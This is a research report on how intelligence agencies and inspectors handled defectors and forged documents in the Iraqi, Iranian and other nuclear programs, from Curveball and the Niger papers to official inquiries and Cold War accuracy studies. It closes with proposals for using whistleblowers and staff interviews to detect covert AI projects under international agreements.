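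The BND passed Curveball's statements to the DIA, which sent out almost 100 reports based on them between January 2000 and September 2001. But the BND would not let Americans question him, saying that he refused to talk to them and, on several occasions, that he did not speak English. One American official did meet him in May 2000, for a medical check of his claim that he had been present at a biological accident. The check was inconclusive, but the official noticed that Curveball spoke excellent English and seemed to have a hangover.

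The DIA did not try to find out whether Curveball could have seen what he described. Its officers regarded themselves as a "conduit" and left the judgment to analysts, who found his story detailed and technically sound. American contractors confirmed that his design would work, but this did not show that Iraq had built it. Technical checks had been much better evidence for Mordechai Vanunu's account, because a plutonium plant is far harder to invent than a fermenter on a truck.

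There was evidence against Curveball's account before the war. In 2001, two foreign services pointed out that satellite images showed a wall across the route he said the trucks took through one site. Analysts set this aside, speculating that the wall might be a temporary structure meant to fool satellites. In April 2002, another service told the CIA that it was inclined to believe much of what he said, but that some of his behavior was typical of fabricators.

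In the autumn of 2002 Tyler Drumheller, the head of the CIA's European division, had lunch with a BND representative and asked for access to Curveball. By Drumheller's account, the German said that Curveball had had a nervous breakdown and might be a fabricator. George Tenet, then the CIA's director, later wrote that the German denied using the word "fabricator" and had only warned that Curveball was a single source whose information nobody could verify. Even that warning was a good reason not to base a case for war on his claims.

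In December, Margaret Henoch, who worked for Drumheller, met the CIA's leading analyst on the subject. Henoch argued that what the agency called corroboration only showed that Curveball had been to the places he described, not that he knew of any weapons work there. The analyst replied that Curveball's information was accurate and that another source supported it. The deputy director's assistant, who had called the meeting, sided with the analyst. In late January the CIA's station in Germany cabled that nobody had been able to verify the information and urged headquarters to think very carefully before using it.

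Powell used it nine days later. Drumheller says he had warned both Tenet and the deputy director, John McLaughlin, before the speech, but both men deny it. McLaughlin wrote in a statement that "no one stepped forward" to call Curveball a fabricator in the months after the speech either. The WMD Commission thought McLaughlin had probably heard some doubts, perhaps in a weaker form, but found no evidence that CIA leaders passed any on to Powell.

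The estimate attributed its claim about mobile plants to "multiple sensitive sources". The numbers of reports give a different impression:

| Source | Reports on mobile plants | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Curveball | About 100 | The CIA and DIA recalled all of them in 2004 as fabricated |
| A second asylum seeker | 1 | He contradicted it in October 2003, but the DIA did not recall it |
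| The INC's major | 1 | The DIA had already issued a fabrication notice in May 2002 |
| A fourth source | 1 | The WMD Commission found that he was also problematic |

Investigators could not properly check Curveball's story until they were in Iraq. His former supervisors said he had lost his job in 1995, the year he claimed the secret program began there. None of the supposed designers knew him. He had described an accident in 1998 that killed 12 people, but travel records showed he was abroad at the time. American troops had found two trailers that looked like his mobile plants, but the Iraq Survey Group concluded that they almost certainly made hydrogen. When CIA officers questioned him in March 2004, he could not explain why a wall blocked the route he said the trailers had used.

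The Germans dispute how much of this was their fault. Kundnani (2011) quotes the memoir of Joschka Fischer, then Germany's foreign minister, who wrote that Berlin had passed on the claims with a warning that they "could be right or could be completely wrong". Five BND officials told the reporters Drogin and Goetz that Curveball had never claimed to make germ weapons or to have seen anyone make them. That is hard to reconcile with the American record, in which he claimed to have been present at a production run. His account may have changed in translation, since he spoke in Arabic and English, the Germans wrote it down in German, and the DIA translated it back into English. But as Kundnani points out, the BND's refusal to give the Americans access to Curveball was part of the problem. It kept them from finding out whether the warning was right. In December 2002 the BND also agreed that they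 could use the information publicly.

### The faxed letter and the Niger papers

The IAEA had already dealt with a forged Iraqi document in 1995. That April someone faxed the agency the first page of a letter to Hussein Kamel, supposedly from a member of a special committee. Zifferero showed Kamel the page in Amman. He linked Hamza to it, although nothing in the interview shows that Hamza wrote it.

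Kamel said the letter was "full of mistakes", beginning with its first phrase, and that nobody would have written to him in such detail. He guessed that a foreign intelligence service, possibly Egypt's, had written it. Kamel might have denied a genuine letter, but Zifferero said that the IAEA had already reached the same conclusion. Because Zifferero gave his own view only after Kamel had answered, Kamel's answer is better evidence than his agreement with Rolf Ekeus about the number of biological warheads.

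The Niger papers did far more harm. In late 2001 and early 2002, a foreign intelligence service sent the CIA three reports that Iraq was buying uranium from Niger. One included the purported verbatim text of an agreement for 500 tons, signed in July 2000. This seemed to fit earlier reporting that Iraq's ambassador to the Vatican had planned to visit Niger in 1999.

In February 2002 the CIA sent Joseph Wilson, a former ambassador, to Niger to ask about the reported sale of uranium to Iraq. A former prime minister of Niger told him he knew of no such contract and would have known if there had been one. But he recalled meeting an Iraqi delegation in June 1999 that he thought wanted to buy uranium. He had let the subject drop because of UN sanctions. Wilson's trip therefore gave some support to the idea that Iraq was interested in buying uranium, but none to the claim that a deal had been made.

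An Italian journalist gave the papers to the US embassy in Rome on 9 October 2002. A State Department analyst thought one of the stamps looked odd. The Christian Science Monitor's *Yellowcake to 'Plamegate'* describes a companion paper in which Iraq and Iran, bitter enemies, were planning a military campaign against world powers from Niger's embassy in Rome. The analyst called this "completely implausible" and suspected all the papers because they had come from one source and looked alike. The Carnegie Endowment notes that his department had already called the claims about African uranium "highly dubious" in its dissent in the October estimate.

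The department told the other agencies of its doubts that month, but the CIA's analysts did not get copies of the papers until months later. They kept using the original reports to answer senior officials' questions and did not mention the doubts. On 28 January 2003, President Bush said in his State of the Union address that Britain had learned of Iraqi efforts to buy African uranium.

The IAEA had been asking for the papers since September and received them in early February. Prospect's *Niger, lies and uranium* reports that the agency's team needed only a few hours to see that they were fake. A letter dated 10 October 2000 carried the signature of a foreign minister who had left office in 1989. The agreement cited an outdated law, and one document mentioned a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", though that date was a Friday. The president's signature was plainly false. The papers also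 had mistakes in their letterheads, stamps, spelling and officials' titles.

Inspectors could find the errors in the Niger documents without secret intelligence. According to VOA, they compared the papers with genuine correspondence from Niger's government. One of the errors could have been found by checking a calendar. On 7 March, Mohamed ElBaradei told the Security Council that the documents were not authentic. The CIA accepted his conclusion four days later in *Iraq's Reported Interest in Buying Uranium From Niger* (2003), and recalled its three original reports in April, after the invasion had begun on 20 March.

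### The Iranian documents of 2004 and 2009

The "alleged studies" are a large set of files that American intelligence obtained in 2004 and later shared with the IAEA. They describe Iranian work on converting uranium, testing high explosives and fitting a new warhead to a missile. Nobody has published a full account of where they came from.

Gareth Porter, a journalist, argued on Common Dreams that the files were forgeries. They named a military scientist, Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, as head of the work they described. The IAEA was already interested in him because he had tried to buy magnets, vacuum equipment and other goods with possible nuclear uses years earlier, when he headed a research center. Iran said the goods were for a university where he lectured, and the IAEA accepted this in February 2008 after checking some of it on site. Porter concluded that someone had invented a story based on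 a mistaken suspicion.

Porter's argument explains why a forger might have chosen Fakhrizadeh, but it is not evidence that there was a forger. Even if all the purchases were innocent, Fakhrizadeh could still have run a weapons project later.

In November 2011 the IAEA judged its information on Iran's weapons work to be credible overall. It said the information came from several governments, its own inquiries and Iran itself, and that these sources agreed on the technical content, the people and organizations involved, and the dates. Iran had conceded that some details in the files were accurate, but said they concerned civilian or conventional military work. Agreement between sources is persuasive only if they are independent, and the IAEA did not publish enough for outsiders to judge whether these were. Accurate names also prove little, since the Niger forgers had used a real minister's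 name.

The Tehran archive, and the uranium particles that the IAEA later found, make it very unlikely that someone invented the whole project. But a forger can mix false pages with true ones, so the archive does not prove that each file from 2004 is genuine. The IAEA could test the files most directly by looking for the originals in its copy of the archive.

The second dispute began on 14 December 2009, when The Times of London published a two-page document in Persian about tests of a neutron initiator. The newspaper presented it as evidence that Iran's weapons program was continuing. A reader asked why the document had no security markings. On 3 January Oliver Kamm, a columnist for the newspaper, explained that the published version was retyped from parts of the original, which contained information that might have exposed the source.

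Porter replied that Iran already knew its own secrets, and that the newspaper could have blacked out anything that identified the copy. He underestimated the danger to a source, because copies can differ in ways an outsider would not notice. But he was right that retyping seriously damaged the paper's value as evidence. It removed the letterhead, stamps and signatures, the features that exposed the Niger papers as forgeries, so readers could no longer tell whether the document was real. Porter also quoted Philip Giraldi, a former CIA officer, as saying that American intelligence considered the paper a forgery, but Giraldi was reporting other people's judgment.

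Some of Porter's other objections concern the newspaper's reporting more than the document. The Times said the document came from a center within an "Institute of Applied Physics", but a chart from the intelligence agency that supplied it showed the two as separate bodies. Porter also argued that a defense department was unlikely to run a bomb program, because Israel, India and Pakistan had all put theirs under atomic energy commissions. Iraq is a clear counterexample, because Kamel ran its military industries and oversaw its nuclear program for long periods.

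The IAEA now believes that Iran tested neutron initiators in 2003, so the subject of the paper was real. Most of the archive's papers are too early to confirm or refute that Iran was still planning such tests years later, as the paper published by The Times indicates, but the decision to continue some neutron research after 2003 makes it more plausible.

### How the false claims got through

Several of the false sources had something to gain. Curveball wanted to stay in Germany. Henoch noticed that Curveball's information had improved over time and that he became less helpful once he had the German equivalent of a green card. Western intelligence officials told The Independent that an underpaid African diplomat had sold the Niger papers to Italian intelligence for a few thousand dollars.

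Hamza gained mostly attention. The CIA had at first dismissed him as an alarmist, but by early 2003 he had published a memoir and was writing columns for Project Syndicate, including "The Inspectors Have Failed Us". Imad Khadduri, another former Iraqi nuclear scientist, wrote on DefenceTalk that the CIA took up Hamza only after Kamel defected. Khadduri was promoting his own book, so he is not a neutral witness. He also repeated the story that Kamel had hidden documents on a chicken farm, which Kamel denied.

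A source who is rewarded may still be telling the truth. The CIA resettled Chang Hsien-yi in the United States, and his reports were good. Claims that grow when the source needs something are a better reason for doubt. Officials can compare the dates of a source's claims with the dates of his asylum hearings or payments. They can also press him for details that could be proved wrong, as Curveball's route through the wall was.

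Coaching is harder to detect. American agencies had repeatedly warned that the INC would use its access to promote its own aims and that hostile intelligence services had penetrated it, according to a senator's speech in the Congressional Record (2006). The major's lie-detector test shows that such tests give little protection. Longer questioning works better, because a coached witness may know his story well but not the building he supposedly worked in or the people at the next desk. It is also safest to count all the defectors from one exile group as a single source until evidence shows they are independent.

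The Niger affair was a clear case of circular reporting. The CIA eventually concluded that the three early reports had come from the same forged papers that later appeared in Rome and seemed to confirm them. According to a declassified record released by the Justice Department, American officials told the IAEA in February 2003 of "two streams of reporting" on Iraq's efforts to get uranium. The CIA could have asked the foreign intelligence service for the document behind its "verbatim text" as soon as the first reports arrived.

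Curveball was also used to corroborate his own claims. After the invasion, officials showed him photographs of the captured trailers, and he said some of the parts were like those in his mobile plants. In May 2003 the CIA and the DIA published a paper that described the trailers as probable weapons plants and relied on him for most of its information about the program. His claims also affected judgments about chemical weapons. A CIA analyst told the WMD Commission that much of the agencies' confidence in those judgments had come from their confidence about biological weapons. Analysts could have avoided this by tracing every report to the person who first made the claim and counting sources rather than reports. Recalling a fabricator's reports electronically, with the warning attached, would have kept the major's claim out of Powell's speech.

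Many of the people who received these claims wanted them to be true, or at least had a stake in them. A CIA memorandum treated the UN inspectors' years of fruitless searches for mobile plants as a sign that Iraq had hidden them well. The US Department of Energy doubted one of the main arguments that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program, but agreed with the conclusion partly because of the Niger claim. One of its analysts later said that the department "didn't want to come out before the war" and say otherwise. When a CIA officer questioned Curveball's reliability in February 2003, a DIA official replied that the CIA was "up to their old tricks". Even after investigators in Iraq had caught Curveball lying, the CIA was slow to admit it because of how the admission would look to its own leaders and the White House (Carnegie Endowment, 2005).

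Analysts can guard against explaining away contrary evidence by writing down in advance what would change their minds. If they had agreed that a blocked route would count against Curveball, they would have found it harder to explain away the wall. A separate team can also argue that the source is false, as a CIA team did with the photographs of al-Kibar. A similar team working on the Niger papers in October 2002 would probably have identified the forgery within a day.

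## What official inquiries and comparisons across cases show

After the invasion of Iraq, three official inquiries tried to explain why American and British intelligence were so wrong about its weapons. All three criticized the handling of human sources, but they disagreed about how far defectors and dissidents were to blame. Iraq was not typical. Two studies of the Cold War record find that American agencies were usually right about other countries' nuclear plans, though a third finds that they exaggerated more often than not. In all six programs compared below, governments were suspicious before the best-known insider or document appeared.

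### Three inquiries into the Iraq failure

The US Senate Intelligence Committee released its report on 9 July 2004. Its staff had spent a year interviewing more than 200 witnesses, and all 17 members approved the 511-page report, according to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA Iraq ‘Failures’ Condemned*. *Iraq Intelligence Failures* (Kerr, 2004) recounts the committee's finding that the main judgments of the October 2002 estimate on Iraq were either exaggerated or unsupported by the underlying reports.

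In conclusions that OnTheIssues reproduces, the committee found that American agencies had depended too heavily on defectors and foreign governments, and had no direct access to many of these sources. The agencies had also relied too much on UN inspectors, without building up enough collection of their own to take over when the inspectors left. The committee found that after 1998 the agencies had no sources of their own on Iraq's weapons. It mostly blamed management and culture, and doubted that more money or staff would help.

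Britain's inquiry, chaired by Lord Butler, reported five days later. The Committee of Privy Counsellors' *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004) is usually called the Butler review. The committee's five members heard 47 witnesses and collected both the intelligence the agencies had accepted and the intelligence they had rejected. They compared it with the papers of the Joint Intelligence Committee, and then with what investigators had found in Iraq by then.

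In March 2005, the WMD Commission, a US presidential commission, wrote in the covering letter to its *Report to the President of the United States* that US intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their prewar judgments about Iraq's weapons. It blamed poor collection, serious errors of analysis and a failure to make clear how much of that analysis was assumption.

The WMD Commission did not blame the agencies for missing what only a handful of Saddam Hussein's advisers knew, such as his decisions to halt nuclear work and destroy his chemical and biological stocks. It thought doubts would have lingered even if a spy had reached one of those advisers. This seems plausible, because Hussein Kamel told inspectors in 1995 that the weapons were gone, and this did little to change American minds. But the commission thought the agencies should have admitted how little they knew. According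 to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’*, the commission considered having no human sources better than "being seduced by a human source who is telling lies".

### What became of Britain's main sources

The Butler review is especially useful because it records how reliable each important British source proved to be. MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, had five main sources on Iraq's chemical and biological weapons. Two of them supplied about two-thirds of the reports it circulated in 2002.

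After the war MI6 rechecked all five sources. The first of the two dominant sources had been accurate on some subjects, but on weapons stocks he could only repeat what he heard from well-placed people in Baghdad. The second had passed on claims from a new contact with links to opposition groups, and MI6 came to have serious doubts about this contact. A third source, whom MI6 described as "on trial", produced two reports in September 2002. One of them helped persuade those drafting the government's public dossier that Iraq was making chemical and biological agents. MI6 withdrew both reports in July 2003, and the man who had supposedly supplied the information denied doing so.

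MI6 still considered the other two sources reliable, and their reports had been less worrying than the rest.

The Committee of Privy Counsellors blamed long chains of informants and questions that took agents beyond what they knew. It also blamed the urgent demand for reports, which led to too much trust in untested agents. Budget cuts in the 1990s had led MI6 to merge the staff who checked reports with the teams that ran agents. One witness said this put the checkers under a team leader whose job was to produce results. Because of secrecy, the government's own technical experts never saw the "on trial" report that influenced the dossier, so they could not check it.

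Claims also lost detail as they moved along the chain. The dossier said that Iraq could deploy some chemical and biological weapons within 45 minutes of an order. The original report said that moving munitions into place took 20 minutes on average and 45 at most, but it didn't specify which munitions. Government analysts had concluded that the report referred to short-range battlefield weapons, but they left this out of the secret assessment and the dossier. MI6 later doubted one of the people in the chain.

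The review rejected over-reliance on dissident Iraqis as a major cause, although a summary published by the Acronym Institute lists it among the review's findings. The review argued that the doubts about the second source's contact had nothing to do with his being a dissident, and that the problem with the refugee who described mobile laboratories came from misunderstandings between intelligence services.

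Later findings undermined this second argument. The refugee was the man the Americans called Curveball. In 2004 MI6 still thought it too early to dismiss everything he had said, but a year later the WMD Commission called him a fabricator. His asylum claim had given him a reason to lie. The review was probably right that dissidents were not the main problem for Britain, but it was too generous about Curveball, the most important of them.

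The review also defended the British claim that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa. It said Britain had intelligence from several sources about the purpose of an Iraqi visit to Niger in 1999, and had not seen the forged Niger papers when it made the claim. Iraq told the IAEA that its ambassador had gone there to deliver an invitation to Niger's president. IAEA officials interviewed the ambassador and did not think he was under pressure to lie, but the agency said it could not prove that Iraq had never sought uranium.

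The review called the claim "well-founded", meaning that it was reasonable on the evidence available, which is weaker than saying it was true. The CIA's three reports on Niger were not independent of each other, and the public cannot tell whether Britain's several sources were.

### How much a second report is worth

The WMD Commission found a similar problem in the president's daily intelligence briefings, where repeated reports on one subject seemed to confirm a claim even when they all came from one source.

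Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 5 percent chance that a certain building contains a secret enrichment plant. The odds are then 1 to 19. A source reports that the plant exists, and the analyst judges that such a report is ten times likelier if the claim is true than if it is false. Multiplying the odds by ten gives 10 to 19:

10 ÷ (10 + 19) ≈ 34%

If a second, independent source of the same quality makes the same report, the odds become 100 to 19:

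100 ÷ (100 + 19) ≈ 84%

But if the second report only repeats the first, the probability stays at 34 percent, because the repeat would have arrived whether or not the plant existed. An analyst who mistakes the repeat for independent confirmation will think the plant very likely exists when it probably does not.

Many sources are only partly independent. Two defectors from the same exile group may each know something, but someone may also have coached them both. If the second defector's report is only twice as likely when the claim is true as when it is false, the odds rise to 20 to 19, a probability of about 51 percent.

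A source's motive also affects the calculation. The factor of ten might mean that the source would report a plant 50 percent of the time if it existed and 5 percent of the time if it did not. If he needs asylum, the chance that he would report a plant that does not exist might be 25 percent. His report is then only twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, and it raises the probability that the plant exists from 5 percent to about 10 percent.

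Analysts must also let evidence lower a theory's probability. American analysts believed that Iraq had bought high-strength aluminum tubes for centrifuges. The tubes matched those in rockets Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996, in both dimensions and material, but when Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, analysts called this a cover story. The WMD Commission said the resulting theory "almost could not be disproved". If analysts would have counted an Iraqi confession as evidence for centrifuges, they should have counted the denial as at least slight evidence against them. The denial might deserve little weight, since Iraq had lied before, but the matching dimensions deserved a lot.

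This method's weakness is that someone has to guess the numbers. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of about 2,000 national security officials, found that they share the general public's biases in judging uncertainty, but that two minutes of training significantly improved their performance. Even rough numbers are useful, because to assign them an analyst has to estimate how likely the report would be if the claim were false.

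### How often agencies have been right

Alex Bollfrass, then a researcher at Harvard, used government archives and declassification requests to compare how well American, British, West German and East German intelligence tracked nuclear programs during the Cold War. In a 2018 article for Good Authority, he reported that American and British estimates were correct well over 90 percent of the time, while the continental European services were wrong about half the time. Underestimates had been ten times as common as overestimates since the 1960s, so the exaggeration of Iraq's program in 2003 was a major exception.

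Bollfrass also found that agencies did worse on large programs and on those that imported a lot of equipment. Estimates were better where IAEA inspections were stricter, even if inspectors were only checking declared plants. Diplomatic commitments also helped, because analysts could learn from the restrictions a government refused to accept.

Miller (2021), in *Learning to Predict Proliferation*, studied the narrower question of whether American analysts correctly judged which countries intended to get nuclear weapons. He examined 199 testable judgments from national estimates written between 1957 and 1966. He counted a judgment as correct if analysts gave an outcome better than even odds and it happened, or worse than even odds and it did not. Close to 80 percent were correct.

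Accuracy improved greatly over the period that average covers. The study's *Online Appendix for "Learning to Predict Proliferation"* puts it at 39 percent in 1957, 56 percent in 1958 and 92 percent in 1960. In the first two years, analysts predicted 32 times that a country would pursue nuclear weapons, and only 14 of those predictions were right. Miller's counts imply that always predicting "no" would have been right about 58 percent of the time in those years, compared with 49 percent for the analysts. From 1960 to 1966, the analysts were right about 87 percent of the time, while always predicting "no" would have been right only 64 percent of the time.

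Miller attributes the improvement to learning from early mistakes. He considers other explanations, including the first American spy satellites, which began operating in 1959. But the satellites concentrated on countries such as China, India and Israel, while accuracy improved most for American allies in Europe and for Japan, and judgments about Israel got worse. In January 1961 an official review of the failure to detect Israel's program sooner called for more intelligence collection and fuller reporting on political motives. The review may have helped later, but accuracy had already risen by 1960.

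Alexander Montgomery, a political scientist at Reed College, reached a more pessimistic conclusion after studying American intelligence on 16 countries' nuclear programs, from Germany in the 1940s to Iraq in the 1990s. According to Koch's *Weapons grade*, he found that the United States had overestimated nine of the programs, including those of Libya, North Korea and Iran. Montgomery thought that existing policy often distorted the analysis, and he mainly recommended separating intelligence work from policymaking. He and Adam Mount developed this research in *Misestimation*, a 2014 article. An earlier conference paper, *Misunderestimation* (2006), describes the American record as uneven, with errors in both directions.

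These findings conflict less than they seem, because the three researchers counted different things. Montgomery counted countries, so one exaggerated program weighs as much as years of accurate reporting on another. Bollfrass counted estimates, and an agency can be right in most of its estimates while badly misjudging a few countries. Miller looked only at intentions, over a single decade, and his sample includes countries such as Denmark and Hungary, where it was easy to conclude that the government did not intend to build nuclear weapons.

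A case's score can also change as new facts emerge. In 2010 Montgomery doubted American warnings that North Korea had a developed uranium enrichment program. That November, North Korea showed a visiting American scientist, Siegfried Hecker, a hall full of centrifuges at Yongbyon.

None of these studies isolates what insiders contributed. One reason may be that good human sources are rare in well-guarded programs. According to Bukharin, the Soviet Union housed its nuclear workers in closed cities, censored their mail and paid them a bonus of half a month's salary if they spent their vacations there. The United States came to rely more on technical collection partly because agents were hard to recruit, so better estimates in the 1960s are not evidence that it had found better spies.

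### Who tells the inspectors

The first leads on Natanz, al-Kibar and the Amad Plan came from national intelligence agencies, which supports Carlson and his colleagues' view that the IAEA depends heavily on information from states.

In Libya's case, British and American agencies spent years tracking A. Q. Khan's supply network. By July 2002, according to the Butler review, British intelligence had concluded that the network was central to all aspects of Libya's nuclear weapons program. In October 2003 the two governments had a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya diverted to Italy, and in December Libya gave up its program. The Libyans then cooperated better with inspectors because they had seen how much foreign governments already knew.

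The same case shows a drawback of relying on states for information. The agencies had delayed closing the network so they could learn more about its customers. This was probably worthwhile, but it gave Khan more time to sell equipment. A state decides when to tell inspectors based on its own interests, which may include keeping an operation going.

Inspectors have also made important discoveries themselves. In 1992 their samples and measurements in North Korea contradicted the government's account of how much plutonium it had separated. In Iran they calculated from their measurements that uranium was missing from the accounts. National agencies may supply the first lead, but a state can dismiss a foreign intelligence report much more easily than a measurement of its own nuclear material.

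Inspectors also supply information to national intelligence agencies. The Butler review found that between 1991 and 1998 most of what Britain knew about Iraq's biological, chemical and missile programs came from UNSCOM. British sources became sparse after inspectors left in December 1998. If a national agency repeats what it learned from inspectors, its report cannot corroborate their findings.

### Six hidden programs compared

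The table gives the date of the earliest suspicion on the public record, so the true date may be earlier. The "decisive source" is the one that did most to show a government or the public what a program was or how far it had got.

| Program | Work began | First known suspicion | Decisive source | Public exposure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | 1970s, with secret enrichment from the early 1980s | By 1981 | Inspections and the papers seized in Baghdad | 1991 | Bombing and inspectors ended it |
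| Israel | Late 1950s | By 1960 | Vanunu, for the public | Reactor in 1960, plutonium plant in 1986 | Israel kept its weapons |
| Taiwan | 1960s | By the 1970s | Chang's reports to the CIA | March 1988 | Taiwan closed it under American pressure |
| Natanz | About 2000 | About the end of 2001 | Satellite images and purchasing data for governments, the NCRI for the public | August 2002 | Inspections began in 2003, but Iran went on to enrich uranium there |
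| Al-Kibar | 2001 | 2003 to 2005 | Photographs copied in 2007 | April 2008 | Israel bombed it in 2007 |
| Amad Plan | About 1999 | By 2004 | Files obtained in 2004, then the Tehran archive | In outline by 2011, in detail in 2018 | Iran halted the main work in 2003 |

Natanz and al-Kibar first came under suspicion probably within two to four years of the start of work. Both were large construction projects that satellites could photograph. The Amad Plan included weapon design and testing, which leave less visible evidence, and the public did not learn how far it had got until about 15 years after it had stopped.

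Public exposure is often delayed because a government chooses to keep quiet. The United States knew about Israel's reactor a quarter of a century before Mordechai Vanunu published photographs of the plutonium plant. It also kept its knowledge of Syria's al-Kibar reactor secret for about a year. Measuring intelligence performance by the dates of newspaper stories would therefore greatly overstate how long governments were ignorant.

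None of the insiders or documents in the table is known to have alerted a government to a program it did not already suspect. Chang Hsien-yi confirmed and updated an old suspicion about Taiwan. The al-Kibar photographs showed the purpose of a building that analysts had already found. Vanunu's figures led outsiders to raise their estimates of Israel's arsenal, sometimes too far. The Baghdad papers proved that Iraq had been designing a bomb.

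Iraq comes closest to an exception. In November 1990 American agencies thought Iraq probably would not have a nuclear weapon before the late 1990s, partly because they had found no coordinated weapons program. Outsiders already suspected that Iraq wanted a bomb, but after the Gulf War defectors were among the sources that showed its program went far beyond what any intelligence service had believed.

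Insiders and documents have more often started searches for particular sites within a known program. For example, ground photographs led IAEA analysts to Marivan and Varamin. The NCRI's announcement about Natanz gave the agency a way to question Iran openly, though it did not start a search.

### What is missing from the record

The table includes only discovered programs, which makes detection look faster than it is. Suppose ten states start secret programs. Foreign agencies discover eight after an average of five years and never notice the other two, which each close after 20 years. The record will show an average delay of five years, but the ten programs will have gone unnoticed for an average of eight years.

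Undiscovered programs also inflate accuracy rates. If analysts said that a country had no weapons program and nobody ever found the one it had, a researcher would count the judgment as correct. When Miller used a different list of which countries had pursued weapons, accuracy fell only slightly, to 75 percent. This suggests that disputed cases have little effect on his results, but no list can include programs that nobody knows about. The National Academies' claim that American intelligence noticed every known weapons effort early has the same limitation.

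Sources that are still secret also distort the record, because whoever spoke publicly gets the credit, as the NCRI did for Natanz. If the United States had an earlier spy in Taiwan, as Albright and Stricker suspect, that person may have done more than Chang to start the American investigation. An unknown insider may also deserve credit for the Iranian files of 2004. Opening more archives could make human sources look more or less important than they do now.

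Programs that a state gave up early are probably also undercounted. They leave fewer buildings and documents, and foreign agencies have less reason to look for them once the work has stopped. The government that gave up the program may prefer silence, as may any ally that pressed it to do so. The end of Taiwan's program might have stayed secret if nobody had asked where Chang had gone. If similar cases remain secret, the public record omits some of the insiders who did the most good.

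Official inquiries have the opposite bias, because governments usually order them after something has gone wrong. Bollfrass points out that investigations by legislators and journalists expose failures and pay little attention to routine competence. The Butler review partly avoided this bias by examining Iraq alongside two cases it judged to be successes, Libya and the Khan network.

This report chose the six cases in the table because an insider, an exile group or a set of documents was prominent in each, so they cannot show how often a hidden program comes to light without such a source. South Africa revealed its own bombs after dismantling them. Satellite photographs revealed North Korea's first plutonium reactor, with no known help from a defector.

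## Models and proposals for exposing secret AI projects through insiders

Several research groups have drafted international agreements to limit advanced AI. These agreements would have to guard against covert AI projects, which a state or company hides from rivals, regulators or the other parties. Many of the drafts rely on insiders to help find them. In the nuclear cases, insiders rarely revealed a program that nobody suspected, but they often showed what a site was for or how far the work had got. Insiders could probably do the same for a large secret data center. They would be much less help with a small research team, which satellites and electricity records would also miss.

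### Three ways of learning from people

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle confirm compliance on its own. Three use devices: security features inside AI chips, taps on the network that connects the chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblower programs, interviews with staff and national intelligence work. States could probably get around the devices until engineers have done much more research, whereas programs that rely on people need little preparation. But according to Baker and colleagues, nobody knows how well these programs would work, because that depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are. A state could limit the secret to a small group that it vets and watches closely.

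People could also help protect the devices from tampering. Someone with experience in chip manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that many people at a manufacturer would normally know about a change to an existing chip's design. A state would also need hardware security researchers to defeat a chip's protections. An academic estimated that the United States has only 100 to 200 of them, so inspectors might be able to approach most of the leading ones.

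The most detailed draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, which wants to halt work on superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a ban on very large training runs and some AI research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check the research ban. Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence gathering would be the most effective against covert projects. His list also includes search warrants, sting operations to catch people willing to join a secret project, and public declarations by leaders that taking part is a serious offense even if a superior orders it. That last idea resembles Joseph Rotblat's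 "societal verification" for nuclear weapons.

Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, rate intelligence gathering from human sources as feasible within a year. The agreement among these proposals carries less weight because Scher is an author of three of them and they draw on one another's work. No such treaty exists, so nobody has tried these programs against a state hiding an AI project.

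### A private channel for staff

An employee of a cheating company or state may be under video surveillance and have a compromised computer, so encrypted email offers little protection. Baker and colleagues therefore propose that staff meet inspectors in person. The agreement would require the employer to regularly send relevant employees to a nearby office that the inspectors had physically secured. Every visit would last the same length of time, so that a long conversation did not give an informant away.

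At the office, each employee would check what the employer had declared about their own work, such as the training code or how the company divided its chips among projects. Representatives of both sides would supervise but could not see the screen. The inspectors would take a cryptographic hash of the files, a short code that changes if anyone alters them, to confirm that the employer had made the same declarations elsewhere. The two sides would agree in advance which questions inspectors could ask, and employees could tell their employer if an inspector pressed them for trade secrets.

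This works well against compartmentalization, because an employee who knows nothing about the project as a whole can still notice a false statement about his own part of it. But the employer chooses whom to send, so Baker and colleagues suggest checking the list against publications and social media, and testing whether visitors know what someone in their position should know. They would also send only the most relevant staff from the largest suppliers, such as the chipmaker TSMC, which has around 100,000 employees.

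These checks suit a known company, but a state with a secret laboratory would not put its researchers on any list. Inspectors would then have to hear from people at the edges of the project, such as construction workers, maintenance staff, accountants and suppliers of chips and electricity. Predictable visits would be another weakness. Iraq planned its crash program to fit between two inspections, and a company could time a short violation the same way.

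Interviews have similar limits. Scher suggests that a researcher's home country might oversee the interviews to prevent misconduct, but an official in the room could also discourage honest answers. He would sponsor research into better lie detection. Baker and colleagues do not recommend that, because governments could abuse the technology.

### Asylum, payment and false reports

The draft treaty would protect employees, contractors, officials and suppliers who report violations, along with their families and close associates. Governments would have to offer them asylum, travel documents and safe transit. Nondisclosure agreements could not stop them from reporting, and mistreating a whistleblower would violate the treaty. Scher and colleagues point out that nothing in the Non-Proliferation Treaty protects an informant from his own government. They cite American precedents, including a 1949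 law that let the CIA bring up to 100 defectors a year into the United States with their immediate families.

Including families is sensible, as Chang Hsien-yi's escape from Taiwan showed. The promise not to retaliate is less useful, because a government that is secretly breaking the treaty's main rule is unlikely to respect its rule about whistleblowers. An insider would therefore depend on another country to get him out.

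Scher's model for payments is the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. That could work well against a company, because the fine pays for the reward. A foreign state may never pay a fine, so the other parties would need a separate fund to pay rewards. The draft treaty does not specify payments, and Scher and colleagues warn that offering them might look like paying citizens to defect.

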